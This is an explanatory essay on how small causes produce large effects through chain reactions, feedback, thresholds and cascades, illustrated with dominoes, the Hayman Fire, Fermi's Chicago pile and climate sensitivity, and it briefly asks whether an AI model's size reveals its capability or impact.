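# How small causes produce large effects, and whether an AI system's size shows what it can do

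## What it means for a small cause to have a large effect

A small cause has a large effect when an event involving little energy, little matter or few people brings about a change many times larger. One infected person can start a pandemic, and the failure of a single power line can black out a country. Physicists, epidemiologists and engineers mostly study such cases separately, but their explanations share a few mechanisms. These mechanisms are also relevant to the newer question of whether an AI system's size shows how much it can do and how much it can change.

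### Proportion and how it fails

Most people expect effects to be in proportion to their causes, and in a linear system they are. Doubling the cause doubles the effect, and two causes acting together produce the sum of what each would produce alone. For example, a spring under a modest weight stretches twice as far when the weight is doubled.

A car's stopping distance does not follow this rule. According to figures from Britain's official Highway Code, reproduced by the motoring organisation RAC, a car at 20 miles per hour travels 6 metres while the driver reacts and another 6 metres while braking. At 40 miles per hour, the reaction distance doubles to 12 metres, in proportion to speed, but the braking distance quadruples to 24 metres, so doubling the speed triples the total stopping distance.

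Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* gives the rule behind these figures as v + v²/20, where v is the speed in miles per hour and the result is in feet. The squared term reflects the car's energy of motion, which grows with the square of its speed and which the brakes have to turn into heat. The same small change can therefore have a larger or smaller effect depending on the system's current state. One extra mile per hour adds about 3 feet to the stopping distance at 20 miles per hour and about 8 feet at 70.

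A slight change in a braking car's speed produces only a slight change in its stopping distance, even though the two are not proportional. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell distinguished systems like this from unstable ones in *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1873. He called a system stable when an infinitely small variation in its present state changes its future state only by an infinitely small amount, and unstable when such a variation can produce a finite difference in a finite time. By this definition, a braking car is stable, but a rock balanced on a mountainside is unstable because a push too weak to measure can send it down. Maxwell's definition anticipates what people now call the butterfly effect, and he drew the same practical conclusion from it, that approximate knowledge of an unstable system's present does not allow anyone to predict its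 future.

### Senses of "small"

Maxwell's examples of such unstable points include "the little spark which kindles the great forest", the word that starts a war and the spore that blights a potato crop. These causes are small in different ways. The spark has little energy and the spore contains little matter. The word takes almost no effort to speak and contains little information, since it can be written in a few letters. A cause can also be small because it involves few people, as when one traveller brings a disease into a city.

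A cause that is small in one of these senses may be large in another, so calling it small without naming the quantity leaves out most of what matters about it. A spore weighs almost nothing but, unlike a spark, it carries the instructions for building an organism that makes more spores. An order to mobilise an army is a short message from one person, but it depends on an institution whose many members have learned to obey such messages.

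We can say how many times larger an effect is than its cause only when both are measured in the same unit. A row of dominoes, each larger than the last, is one of the few familiar cases where they can be. In 1983 the physicist Lorne Whitehead described a row of thirteen, the first less than 10 millimetres high, which he set off with a nudge from a piece of cotton. According to Futility Closet's *The Bigger They Are* (2022), the nudge supplied 0.024 microjoules of energy and the fall of the thirteenth domino released 51 joules, about two billion times as much.

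Each domino gained its energy when somebody stood it on end, as Physics World's *How many dominoes will topple a cathedral tower?* explains. Tipping a domino over takes much less energy than its fall releases, and the surplus lets it knock over a larger neighbour. In *Domino Magnification*, a mathematical analysis of such rows, van Leeuwen (2013) calls the difference in potential energy between an upright domino and a fallen one the "fuel" of the process.

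The stored energy grows steeply because each domino is both heavier and taller than the last. If each domino is 1.5 times as tall as the one before it, with the same shape and material, it has 1.5³ times the mass, and its centre of gravity is 1.5 times as high. It therefore stores 1.5⁴ times as much energy, or about five times as much. For a nine-domino classroom version, which has eight such steps, Vanderbilt University's *Dominoes For Chain Reaction (Exponential Release of Gravitational Potential Energy)* puts the total increase at about 431,000-fold.

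In van Leeuwen's idealised model, each domino can be at most about twice as tall as the last, even under the favourable assumptions that dominoes do not slip on the floor but slide over one another without friction. Beyond that ratio, the falling dominoes cannot push the next one past its tipping point, and the row stops. Within this limit, a short row can still topple a very tall domino. Physics World calculates that a row starting from a standard 4.8-centimetre domino would need 20 dominoes to topple one as tall as Utrecht's 112-metre cathedral tower if each were 1.5 times the height of the last, and only 12 if each were twice the height.

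### The match and the forest

When people speak of "the cause", they often fail to distinguish a trigger from standing conditions. A trigger is the event that sets an outcome off, and standing conditions are whatever must already be in place for the trigger to have its effect. In the domino example, Whitehead's nudge was the trigger, and the upright, carefully spaced dominoes were the standing conditions.

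A match and a dry forest have the same relation. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *British thermal units (Btu)* puts the heat from one burning match at about 1 Btu, enough to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and the heat in a cord of wood, a stack of 128 cubic feet, at 20 million Btu. Kennard and Varner's *Heat Content (Heat Yield, Caloric Value, Heat of Combustion)* gives a standard value of 18,620 kilojoules per kilogram for forest fuels, so a kilogram of dry twigs and needles holds the heat of roughly 17,600 matches. The match only heats a little of this material to the temperature at which it burns by itself. After that, the fire's energy comes from the wood.

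The Hayman Fire, which burned in Colorado in June 2002, shows how much the standing conditions can contribute. A Forest Service employee pleaded guilty to setting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Culprit in fire testifies in lawsuit* reports that she testified to burning a letter as a "symbolic gesture" of her failing marriage. Investigators believed she started the fire deliberately, according to Associated Press' *Woman Pleads Guilty in CO Wildfire* (2003). In either case, one person with a flame started a fire that destroyed 133 homes and burned more than 138,000 acres.

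Graham (2003), in *Hayman Fire Case Study*, a Forest Service summary of work by more than 60 scientists and professionals, describes the conditions in which that flame spread. Below-normal precipitation since 1998 had dried the region, and most large dead logs held less than 10 percent moisture. Decades of putting fires out had left plenty of vegetation to burn. The fuel was nearly continuous for at least 10 miles downwind, and the trees had low branches that let flames climb from the ground into the crowns. The wind blew straight along a river valley. Finney, Bartlette and colleagues (2003), in *Fire Behavior, Fuel Treatments, and Fire Suppression on the Hayman Fire*, add that humidity was 9 percent when the fire began and that gusts reached 33 miles per hour. The fire covered about an acre when first reported, and air tankers, helicopters and ground crews attacked it quickly but could not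 contain it.

Nobcan rerun June 2002 to see whether the same flame would have done this in a wet year, but the 1910 fires in the northern Rocky Mountains come close to a test, because they were already burning when the weather changed. By the middle of that August, Graham writes, more than 1,700 fires were burning across western Montana and northern Idaho, and most forest managers thought the region could get through them if no strong dry winds arrived. The winds came on 20 and 21 August, and more than 3.1 million acres had burned by the time the fires died down.

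The 1910 case also complicates the vocabulary, because the fires had been burning for weeks before the wind arrived. It would be natural to call the wind the trigger and the fires a standing condition. In this usage, the trigger is the cause that came last, regardless of how much it contributed.

The number of triggers also doesn't predict the damage well. Graham's figures work out to roughly 1,800 acres burned per fire start in 1910 and about 4,500 for each of the 78 starts in Montana's Bitterroot Valley in 2000. The Hayman Fire burned 138,000 acres from one start, and the Rodeo-Chediski Fire in Arizona, also in 2002, burned more than 450,000 from two. These fires differed in terrain, weather and firefighting, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

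### How effects multiply

Standing conditions supply the means for a large effect, and some mechanism has to connect them to the trigger. Four mechanisms account for most of the well-studied cases:

- In a chain reaction, each event causes further events of the same kind, as in the nuclear reactor that physicists first ran in Chicago in 1942.
- In positive feedback, a system's output returns as input that increases the output, as when a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker.
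- A threshold is a level of pressure or participation at which a person, a part or a whole system changes state, so that one more small push can do what many earlier pushes did not.
- In a cascading failure, the breakdown of one part shifts its load onto other parts, which then break down as well.

Real events often combine these mechanisms. A forest fire is a chain reaction in which burning trees ignite others. Each tree also has an ignition threshold, and the fire's heat dries the fuel ahead of it, which is a form of feedback.

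Two quantities describe how such a process grows. The multiplication factor, R, is the average number of further events that one event causes. The generation time is the average time between an event and the events it causes or, in a feedback loop, the time to complete one loop. If R stays constant, one initial event leads on average to R² events in the second generation and Rⁿ in the nth.

With R equal to 2, the number doubles every generation. One becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, a little over a million after twenty, and about a billion after thirty. An observer would see little for most of that time, because after twenty doublings the number is still less than a thousandth of what it will be after thirty.

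Small differences in R have large effects over many generations. With R at 1.1, one event grows to about 17 after thirty generations and takes about 217 generations to reach a billion. With R at 0.9, the average after thirty generations is about 0.04, so nearly all such chains have died out. The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. Thirty doublings take a month if each takes a day, and thirty years if each takes a year.

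Each domino in the row knocks over exactly one more, so R is 1 and the number falling per generation stays constant. The energy of each fall grows, but only because someone built the row with progressively larger dominoes. A large effect can therefore come from events that multiply or from events that increase in size, and a forecaster needs to know which is happening.

No process keeps doubling forever. Saturation is the slowing of growth as whatever feeds it runs out, such as susceptible people in an epidemic or unburned fuel in a fire. The Hayman Fire slowed sharply when measured in doublings. It grew from about one acre to between 1,000 and 1,200 acres overnight, which is ten doublings in some fifteen hours. The next day it grew past 60,000 acres, a little under six more doublings. Over the remaining nineteen days it doubled only slightly more than once.

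The fire stopped growing partly because of saturation. A fire burns mainly along its edge, since the ground behind it has little left to burn, and Finney and colleagues record that one head of the fire stopped at the border of an area treated with a prescribed burn eight months earlier. But the wind also dropped on 10 June, crews cleared firelines, and moist monsoon weather arrived. Whether growth could start again depends partly on whether it ended because the fuel ran out or because other conditions changed.

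### Small files and large questions

The same distinctions apply to AI. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which consist largely of parameters, numbers set by training. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Does this size limit what the model can do?

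Whether an AI system is a small cause depends partly on what is measured. The model's file has almost no mass, and copying it takes little energy. But producing it may have taken a very large amount of training compute, the arithmetic operations used to set the model's parameters, and the file's size in gigabytes doesn't show how much. The model also needs computation each time somebody uses it, and that amount can be large too.

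People who find a small model reassuring usually make two inferences, often without separating them. The first is that because the model has few parameters, it can complete few difficult tasks. This is a claim about the system itself, and researchers can test it by giving models of different sizes the same tasks. The second is that because the model can do only modest things, it will change little in the world. How much it changes depends on a great deal outside the model, including how many copies run, what those copies have access to and how people respond to them.

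Either inference can fail while the other holds. A small model might be highly capable and still have no effect because nobody runs it. A model of limited ability might have a large effect if millions of copies ran at once, or if a single copy reached a system that was already close to failing. Similarly, a match has the same capability in a wet forest as in a dry one, but its effect can be very different. A developer who tests a small model on programming problems therefore learns something about what it can do, but very little about what will happen after its release.

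## Chain reactions: when each event causes more than one other

A chain reaction grows when each event causes, on average, more than one other, unlike a row of dominoes, where each fall causes exactly one more. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues ran a nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. It is a good example because they estimated its multiplication factor to four decimal places and recorded how fast the reaction grew.

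### The Chicago reactor

In a nuclear chain reaction, each event is a fission. When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones and release more neutrons. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) assumed that each fission released 2.2 neutrons on average and 200 million electronvolts of energy. In a reactor like the one he described, a neutron has usually slowed to about a fortieth of an electronvolt by the time it causes a fission, so the fission releases about eight billion times the neutron's kinetic energy. That is still a tiny amount of energy by everyday standards, since producing half a watt of power takes about 16 billion fissions a second.

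R would be 2.2 if all 2.2 neutrons caused fissions, but most of them do not. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, captures many neutrons without splitting, impurities absorb others, and some escape through the surface. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* explains that fast neutrons are especially unlikely to cause further fissions. Fermi's group therefore spread lumps of uranium through blocks of graphite, whose carbon atoms slow neutrons by collision and absorb few of them. The finished pile, as physicists then called a reactor, contained about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide, in layers roughly four inches thick.

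The pile had to be large because neutrons arise throughout its volume but escape only at its surface. As a pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Fermi's colleagues had estimated from smaller test piles that R would be about 1.04 for the oxide and 1.07 for the metal in an infinitely large pile, where no neutrons escape. In the real pile, R rose gradually as the crews added layers. It reached 1 at about the 56th layer and was about 1.0006 with the 57th in place.

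The 57th layer therefore changed R by less than a tenth of one percent. It differed little in weight and composition from the layer beneath it. It mattered because it raised R from about 1 to slightly above 1, and a chain reaction behaves differently when R is above 1 than when it is below 1.

Fermi knew at about which layer R would reach 1 before the pile got there. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so there was always some activity to measure. Each night the group left indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and each morning they counted the radioactivity that the neutrons had induced in it. The count was 42 a minute at 15 layers, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this count. The result should fall to zero when R reached 1. It fell from 390 at 15 layers to 9.5 at 54, and the curve through the points met zero at about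 layer 56. The number of layers alone would have given no reason to expect a change there.

As a precaution, the group put strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile well before it reached this size. Any one strip was enough to keep R below 1. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the pile had three sets of control rods on the day of the test. Electric motors moved one set. The second was an emergency rod held by a rope, which the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. George Weil, another physicist, moved the last rod by hand.

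Weil drew his rod out in steps. After each step the neutron counters clicked faster for a few minutes, then settled at a new rate that Fermi had predicted. R was still below 1, so each chain started by a spontaneous neutron soon ended, and the steady supply of these neutrons kept the number of chains steady. In mid-afternoon, Weil pulled the rod out another foot. This time the count kept climbing, by the same proportion each minute.

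Unlike the forest fires in the last section, the pile didn't need a new trigger. The spontaneous neutrons that started its chains had been there all along, and for weeks they had been harmless. When Weil removed the cadmium, he changed a standing condition, and the same neutrons became enough to start a self-sustaining reaction.

Accounts differ on how long the reactor then ran. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the group watching for 28 minutes, from 3:25 p.m. until Fermi ordered the emergency rod in at 3:53, but a footnote gives 3:36 as the accepted official time of the last control rod withdrawal, which would leave 17 minutes. Invention & Technology puts the critical moment at 3:42. Argonne National Laboratory instead gives 28 minutes as the time the group needed to reach a self-sustaining reaction. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) puts the critical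 period at 4.5 minutes, at about half a watt, though this may cover only the time near full power.

The neutron intensity grew faster the further the cadmium strips were pulled out. Fermi found that with one of the strips only a centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to grow by a factor of 2.7. With all the cadmium out, it doubled about every minute.

### Why the reaction grew slowly

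The doubling time and R together give the length of one generation. Doubling takes n generations, where 1.0006ⁿ = 2, so n is ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155. If that many generations took a minute, each lasted about 0.05 seconds.

Fermi also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, the time in which the intensity grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. At R = 1.0006 this takes about 1,667 generations, so each lasts about 0.07 seconds. Yudkowsky (2008) retells the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* as an inexact analogy for self-improving AI. He has the intensity doubling every two minutes, which would give a generation time of 0.1 seconds. He or an earlier writer may have mistaken the relaxation time for the doubling time. Fermi's own figures support a generation time of 0.05 to 0.07 seconds.

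Even the shortest of these times is surprisingly long. According to Invention & Technology, a fission chain normally runs through thousands of generations a second, so each generation should last a thousandth of a second or less.

Slightly less than 1 percent of the neutrons come from the radioactive decay of the fragments that fission leaves behind, typically some ten seconds after the fission. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and the rest prompt neutrons. If 1 percent of neutrons arrive after ten seconds and the other 99 percent arrive almost at once, the average wait is about a tenth of a second, and nearly all of it comes from the delayed neutrons.

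In Chicago, prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the chain reaction. With 1 percent of the neutrons delayed, the multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone was 0.99 × 1.0006, or about 0.991. Chains of prompt neutrons therefore kept dying out, and the reaction as a whole could grow only as fast as delayed neutrons arrived to start new ones. Once R exceeds about 1.01, prompt neutrons alone are enough to sustain growth, and growth no longer has to wait for the delayed ones.

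If all the neutrons had been prompt and the chain had run at 1,000 generations a second, with R still at 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. At that rate, it would have grown about four million billion times in a minute, but the pile would have damaged itself long before then. The safety rods, which took about two seconds to go in, might have stopped this growth, but they would have been too slow if R had been slightly higher. At 1.01, the intensity would have grown more than 400 million times in those two seconds.

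The delayed neutrons made control easy. The operators could hold the reaction steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two every so often, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. Fermi's colleagues had built a circuit to do this automatically, but they hardly used it. R alone is therefore little guide to whether people can control a growing process, which also depends on how long a generation lasts compared with the time they take to respond.

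### How large a chain becomes

A fission chain is a branching process, in which each event independently causes some number of further events, possibly none. The average of that number is R. The process is subcritical when R is below 1, critical when it equals 1 and supercritical when it is above 1. In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, the physicist Bouchaud (2024) applies the same model to sand avalanches, epidemics, waves of bankruptcy and word of mouth.

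The difference between an R of 1.1 and an R of 0.9 is already large after 30 generations, and it is much larger after 100. One initial event leads to an average of about 13,800 events in the 100th generation if R is 1.1, and about 0.00003 if R is 0.9.

Let T be the average number of events in a subcritical chain, counting every generation. The first event counts as 1 and causes on average R further events, each of which starts a chain with the same average size T. So T = 1 + RT, which gives T = 1/(1 − R). The average chain contains 2 events when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99.

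This formula explains why the counts rose in the unfinished pile. The supply of spontaneous neutrons grew only gradually as the crews added uranium, but the average chain that each neutron started became much longer as R approached 1. Yudkowsky contrasts an R of 0.9994 with the 1.0006 that Fermi reached, and the formula also shows how large that difference is. At 0.9994 the average chain ends after about 1,667 fissions, while at 1.0006 only the uranium or the control rods limit the average.

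When R is close to 1, chains vary so widely in size that the average is a poor summary. Bouchaud explains that when R is exactly 1, every chain eventually stops, but the average size is infinite. For large S, the probability that a chain has size S is proportional to S^(−3/2), so a chain of 1,000 events is about 32 times less likely than one of 100. The probability that a chain exceeds size S falls more slowly, as S^(−1/2), so chains of more than 10,000 events are only ten times rarer than chains of more than 100. The average is infinite because the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than the size grows.

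The Poisson distribution describes how many times something happens when there are many independent opportunities, each with a small chance. If the number of events that each event causes follows this distribution and R is 1, then 37 percent of initial events cause nothing, about 8 percent start a chain of more than 100 events, and about 0.08 percent start one of more than a million. The initial events are identical in every case, so someone who examined the start of a million-event chain would not find an unusual cause.

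In a system slightly below the critical point, chain sizes closely follow the S^(−3/2) pattern up to roughly 1/(1 − R)², beyond which their frequency declines exponentially. When R is 0.99, for example, the average chain has 100 events, but chains of around 10,000 occasionally occur. An engineer or insurer who planned for the average would be badly unprepared for them.

### Why supercritical chains often die out

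An R above 1 makes unlimited growth possible but does not guarantee it. The first event may cause nothing, or it may cause two events that each cause nothing. To find the chance that a chain dies out, call that chance q. A chain dies out if every event directly caused by the first one starts a chain that dies out. If there are n such events, the probability of this is qⁿ, because they act independently. Averaging qⁿ over all possible values of n, with Poisson probabilities, gives the equation

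q = e^(R(q − 1)).

The value q = 1 always satisfies this equation. When R is above 1, a smaller value does too, and that smaller value is the chance that the chain dies out. It can be found by repeated substitution, though not by ordinary algebra. With R at 1.1, putting q = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.33, the probability that the first event causes nothing. Putting 0.33 back in gives 0.48, then 0.56, then 0.62. These are the chances that the chain has ended by the first, second, third and fourth generations, and with further substitutions they level off at about 0.82.

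When each event causes 1.1 others on average (R = 1.1), about 82 percent of chains die out, most of them within a few generations. At R = 2, about 20 percent still die out. After 100 generations at R = 1.1, the average is 13,800 events, but almost no chain is close to that average. More than four in five have no events left, and the rest average about 78,000. Chains are more likely to die out when a few events cause most of the others, as happens in some epidemics.

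When R is only slightly above 1, the chance that a chain grows without limit is proportional to R − 1, and in the Poisson case it is about 2(R − 1). As an approximation for the Chicago pile, the Poisson formula gives about 0.12 percent. Even in a supercritical reactor, roughly 999 of every 1,000 fission chains that began with a single event died out. The reaction grew anyway because the uranium kept starting new chains.

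Repeated attempts can make a large outcome likely even when each attempt will probably fail. At R = 1.1, the chance that ten independent chains all die out is q¹⁰, or about 14 percent. The chance that five all die out is 38 percent, so someone who had seen five attempts fail could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system was safe. When R is below 1, however, more attempts produce more small chains but never one that grows indefinitely.

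### Chains with several types of event

Using a single R means assuming that all events are alike, and often they are not. Earthquakes on one kind of fault may set off earthquakes on another, and a bank's failure has different consequences from a shop's. When events differ, the multiplication factor for any one link can be misleading. Suppose each event of type A causes four of type B, and each B causes on average 0.2 of type A. Someone who saw only that each A event causes four others would expect explosive growth. But over two generations the number of A events is multiplied by 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, so the chain dies out.

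Mathematicians handle such cases by arranging the multiplication factors in a matrix, a square table with one number for each pair of types. The number in row i and column j is the average number of type-i events that one type-j event directly causes. When a mix of types keeps the same proportions from one generation to the next, the factor by which each generation multiplies it is called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue takes the place of R. In the example just given, it is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. Every chain eventually dies out if the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

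Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo (2026), in *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes*, show that a chain of events that eventually dies out may first become very large if types of event influence one another mainly in one direction. In an invented example, each A event causes on average 0.9 further A events and 2 B events, while each B event causes on average 0.9 further B events and no A events. Both types are subcritical, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages is 0.9. Yet in a chain that starts with one A event, the average number of events per generation rises to about eight in the ninth generation before it starts to fall.

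The totals differ even more. Without the link from A to B, the average chain would contain 10 events. With it, those 10 A events start 20 chains of type B, each averaging 10 events, so the average total is 210. The eigenvalue is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many events of its own type each event causes, not on the one-way link from A to B. An observer who watched the first nine generations would probably conclude, wrongly, that the process was supercritical.

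Sornette and colleagues also found that one-way links between types make very large chains more common when each type is at the critical point. The S^(−3/2) rule holds for one critical type. If its events trigger events of a second critical type, the total number of events in the first chain, which varies widely, sets how many chains start in the second. S of these second-type chains typically contain about S² events in total, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls only as the fourth root of that size. The exponent 3/2 becomes 5/4, and a third critical stage makes it 9/8. With one stage, a chain 10,000 times larger is 100 times rarer. With two stages it is 10 times rarer, and with three only about 3 times.

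They apply this to a problem in earthquake research. Standard models, which treat all earthquakes as one type, produce fewer foreshocks (smaller earthquakes that precede a large one) than real records contain. In their simulations, stronger one-way links between types of fault made a small earthquake more likely to lead to a very large one, even though the largest eigenvalue and the average number of earthquakes each one directly caused stayed the same. The increase was greatest for the largest earthquakes. One-way links could therefore produce extra foreshocks without any change in the underlying conditions. Since the comparison is between simulations, it does not establish how much of the excess in real records these links explain.

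The results depend on the links running one way. In the invented example, suppose that each B event also causes an average of 0.01 A events. A events then cause B events, some of which cause more A events. This feedback raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.9 to about 1.04, so a process that was certain to die out can now grow until something else stops it.

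## Feedback: how a loop multiplies its input, and what stops it

In a feedback loop, a change passes round one system and returns to where it began, whereas the events in a chain reaction can happen in different places, like fissions in separate lumps of uranium. More Grumbine Science's *Feedback* (2009) describes how, when a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker, a slight noise such as somebody putting papers on a stand grows into a howl after a few rounds. If the microphone is further away, the sound returns weaker than the original and the noise dies out, even though the loop is still there.

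### Once round the loop

The feedback fraction, f, is the share of an output change that returns as further change in the same direction. Suppose that a push would raise a system's output by 1 unit without feedback, and that f is 0.5. The first unit returns as another 0.5, which returns as 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f).

This is the formula for the average size of a subcritical chain, with f in place of R, and it follows from the same reasoning. Engineers call the total the gain, G. It is the factor by which feedback multiplies the original effect.

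An increase of 0.05 in f raises the gain much more when f is already high. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the gain from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the gain from 10 to 20.

When f is 1, each pass adds as much as the first, so the total keeps rising. When f is above 1, each pass adds more than the last. The formula no longer applies, because it assumes that the total settles. With f at 2, it gives a meaningless −1. Positive feedback runs away only if f reaches 1. Roe (2008), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback in the earth sciences, corrects the common belief that it always does.

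A system with a high gain also takes longer to settle. When f is 0.5, the first ten terms of the sum make up 99.9 percent of the total. It takes 66 terms to reach that share when f is 0.9, and 135 when f is 0.95. In the simplest climate model that Roe describes, the response time is proportional to the gain. If heat also has to diffuse into the deep ocean, the response time is proportional to the square of the gain, so doubling the gain quadruples it. Early measurements of a high-gain system can therefore miss most of the eventual effect.

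### Ice, water vapour and clouds

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it radiates that much more heat to space. If nothing else changed, this would take about 1.2°C of warming.

Other things do change as the planet warms. The air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Scientists recognised both loops long before they spoke of feedback. According to Roe, Croll used the link between ice and temperature in an 1864 theory of the ice ages, and Arrhenius allowed for water vapour in his 1896 estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

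In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) took estimates of f from studies of two sets of climate models. The total was 0.70 for the first set and 0.62 for the second. Ice contributed about 0.1 in both, clouds about 0.2, and water vapour 0.42 in the first and 0.31 in the second. The water vapour figures include a partly offsetting effect, which arises because the levels of the atmosphere that radiate heat to space warm faster than the surface (LibreTexts, *Feedback*).

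The combined effect of several feedbacks is calculated by adding their feedback fractions, not their gains. Rounded values are 0.1 for ice, 0.2 for clouds and 0.4 for water vapour. With ice as the only feedback, the gain is 1.11, and the warming rises from 1.2°C to about 1.3°C. With water vapour and clouds already included, f is 0.6 and the warming is 3°C, and adding ice raises it to 4°C. The same ice feedback adds more in the second case because the warming it causes also puts more water vapour into the air and changes the clouds, which causes further warming. Studying each loop separately and adding up the results would therefore badly underestimate the total.

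### A symmetric error with a lopsided result

Nobody knows f exactly. Roe and Baker represented the uncertainty as a bell curve centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so that f was as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount. The outcome is not symmetric:

| f | Gain | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (one standard deviation below) | 2.1 | 2.5°C |
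| 0.65 (central value) | 2.9 | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 (one standard deviation above) | 4.5 | 5.5°C |

If f is 0.13 below the central estimate, the warming is about 0.9°C lower, and if f is 0.13 above it, the warming is about 2°C higher. The gain is 11 when f is 0.91, two standard deviations above the central estimate. For small errors, the uncertainty in the gain is roughly the uncertainty in f multiplied by the square of the gain, so at a gain of 3 it is about nine times the uncertainty in f.

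Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the individual processes would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Their formula supports this conclusion for moderately high outcomes but not for the most extreme ones. If the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C stays at about 18 percent. The chance of more than 8°C, including values of f at which the formula breaks down, falls from about 16 percent to about 2 percent.

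In *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) objected that this analysis treats f as constant however much the planet warms. They added a term that lets the feedback change with temperature and found that the response stays finite even when f is 1. For example, if the share returned falls by 0.05 for every 1.2°C of warming, the three gains in the table become about 1.8, 2.2 and 2.8, and a system that starts with f at 1 settles at a gain of about 4.5. The result is still lopsided, but much less so.

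Roe and Baker had considered this possibility. They estimated that changes in the water vapour feedback and in the planet's heat radiation were equivalent to lowering f by only 0.01 or 0.02, and that removing the lopsidedness would take changes about 25 times as large. Zaliapin and Ghil replied that this check still relied on a linear approximation and a model that was already almost linear.

They are right that the infinite response at f = 1 comes from the approximation. But their extra term reduces the risk of extreme warming only if feedback weakens as the planet warms. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment, concludes from models and past climates that the overall feedback instead becomes more amplifying at higher temperatures.

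The chapter also shows that the range could narrow more than Roe and Baker expected. In 2007, most studies put the likeliest warming between 2°C and 4.5°C. Forster and colleagues give a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. They had roughly halved the uncertainty about clouds since the previous assessment, and also used measured warming and evidence from past climates. Such evidence constrains the total response directly, without adding up uncertain values of f. Their wider "very likely" range is still lopsided, extending 1°C below the best estimate and 2°C above it.

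### Growth that depends on its own size

In the climate example, a single push moves a system to a new balance. Other loops have no balance to settle at, because the amount of something sets how fast it grows. A simple law covers many of them:

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the amount, dA/dt is its rate of growth, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If A and k both start at 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, eᵗ for p = 1 and 1/(1 − t) for p = 2. They start out almost identical:

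| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

The cases differ in how long each doubling takes. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When p is 2, each takes half as long as the one before: 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. These times never add up to more than 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

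A fire that spreads outward at a steady speed has an exponent of 0.5, because the length of its burning edge grows with the square root of the burned area. Some epidemics also grow more slowly than exponentially at first. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* lists outbreaks of Ebola, smallpox, measles and several other diseases in which researchers have found this pattern.

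With any exponent p above 1, the growing quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. At p = 1.1, this happens at time 10. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves* excludes such exponents from its epidemic model for this reason. Real growth always stops following the law before that point. If the unit of time in the table were a year, the thirtieth doubling at p = 2 would take about 0.03 seconds, and hardly anything that people build or breed, and hardly any infection, can double that fast.

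An exponent above 1 can still describe a limited period well, and researchers have used such exponents to model human population growth and AI research. The law must fail by the date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity, but we can't tell from that date how large A will be when it fails.

### What brings growth to an end

Saturation is one way that growth ends. The standard description of it is the logistic equation,

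dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K),

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling, the bracket is 0.5. The amount added per unit of time is greatest at this point, which mathematicians call the inflection point, and it shrinks afterwards. Plotted over time, A traces an S-curve.

Growth can also cause a response that opposes it, even when nothing is running out. This is negative feedback, in which f is below zero and the gain is below 1. The Earth's heat radiation works this way. It rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a 1 percent rise in temperature increases it by about 4 percent. The 1.2°C figure already includes this effect, and warming could run away only if the positive feedbacks overcame it.

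Engineers use negative feedback to make unreliable parts behave reliably. Harold Black thought of the method in 1927 while trying to remove distortion from telephone relays. According to Roe, the idea seemed so implausible that Black waited more than nine years for a patent, and the British patent office insisted on a working model.

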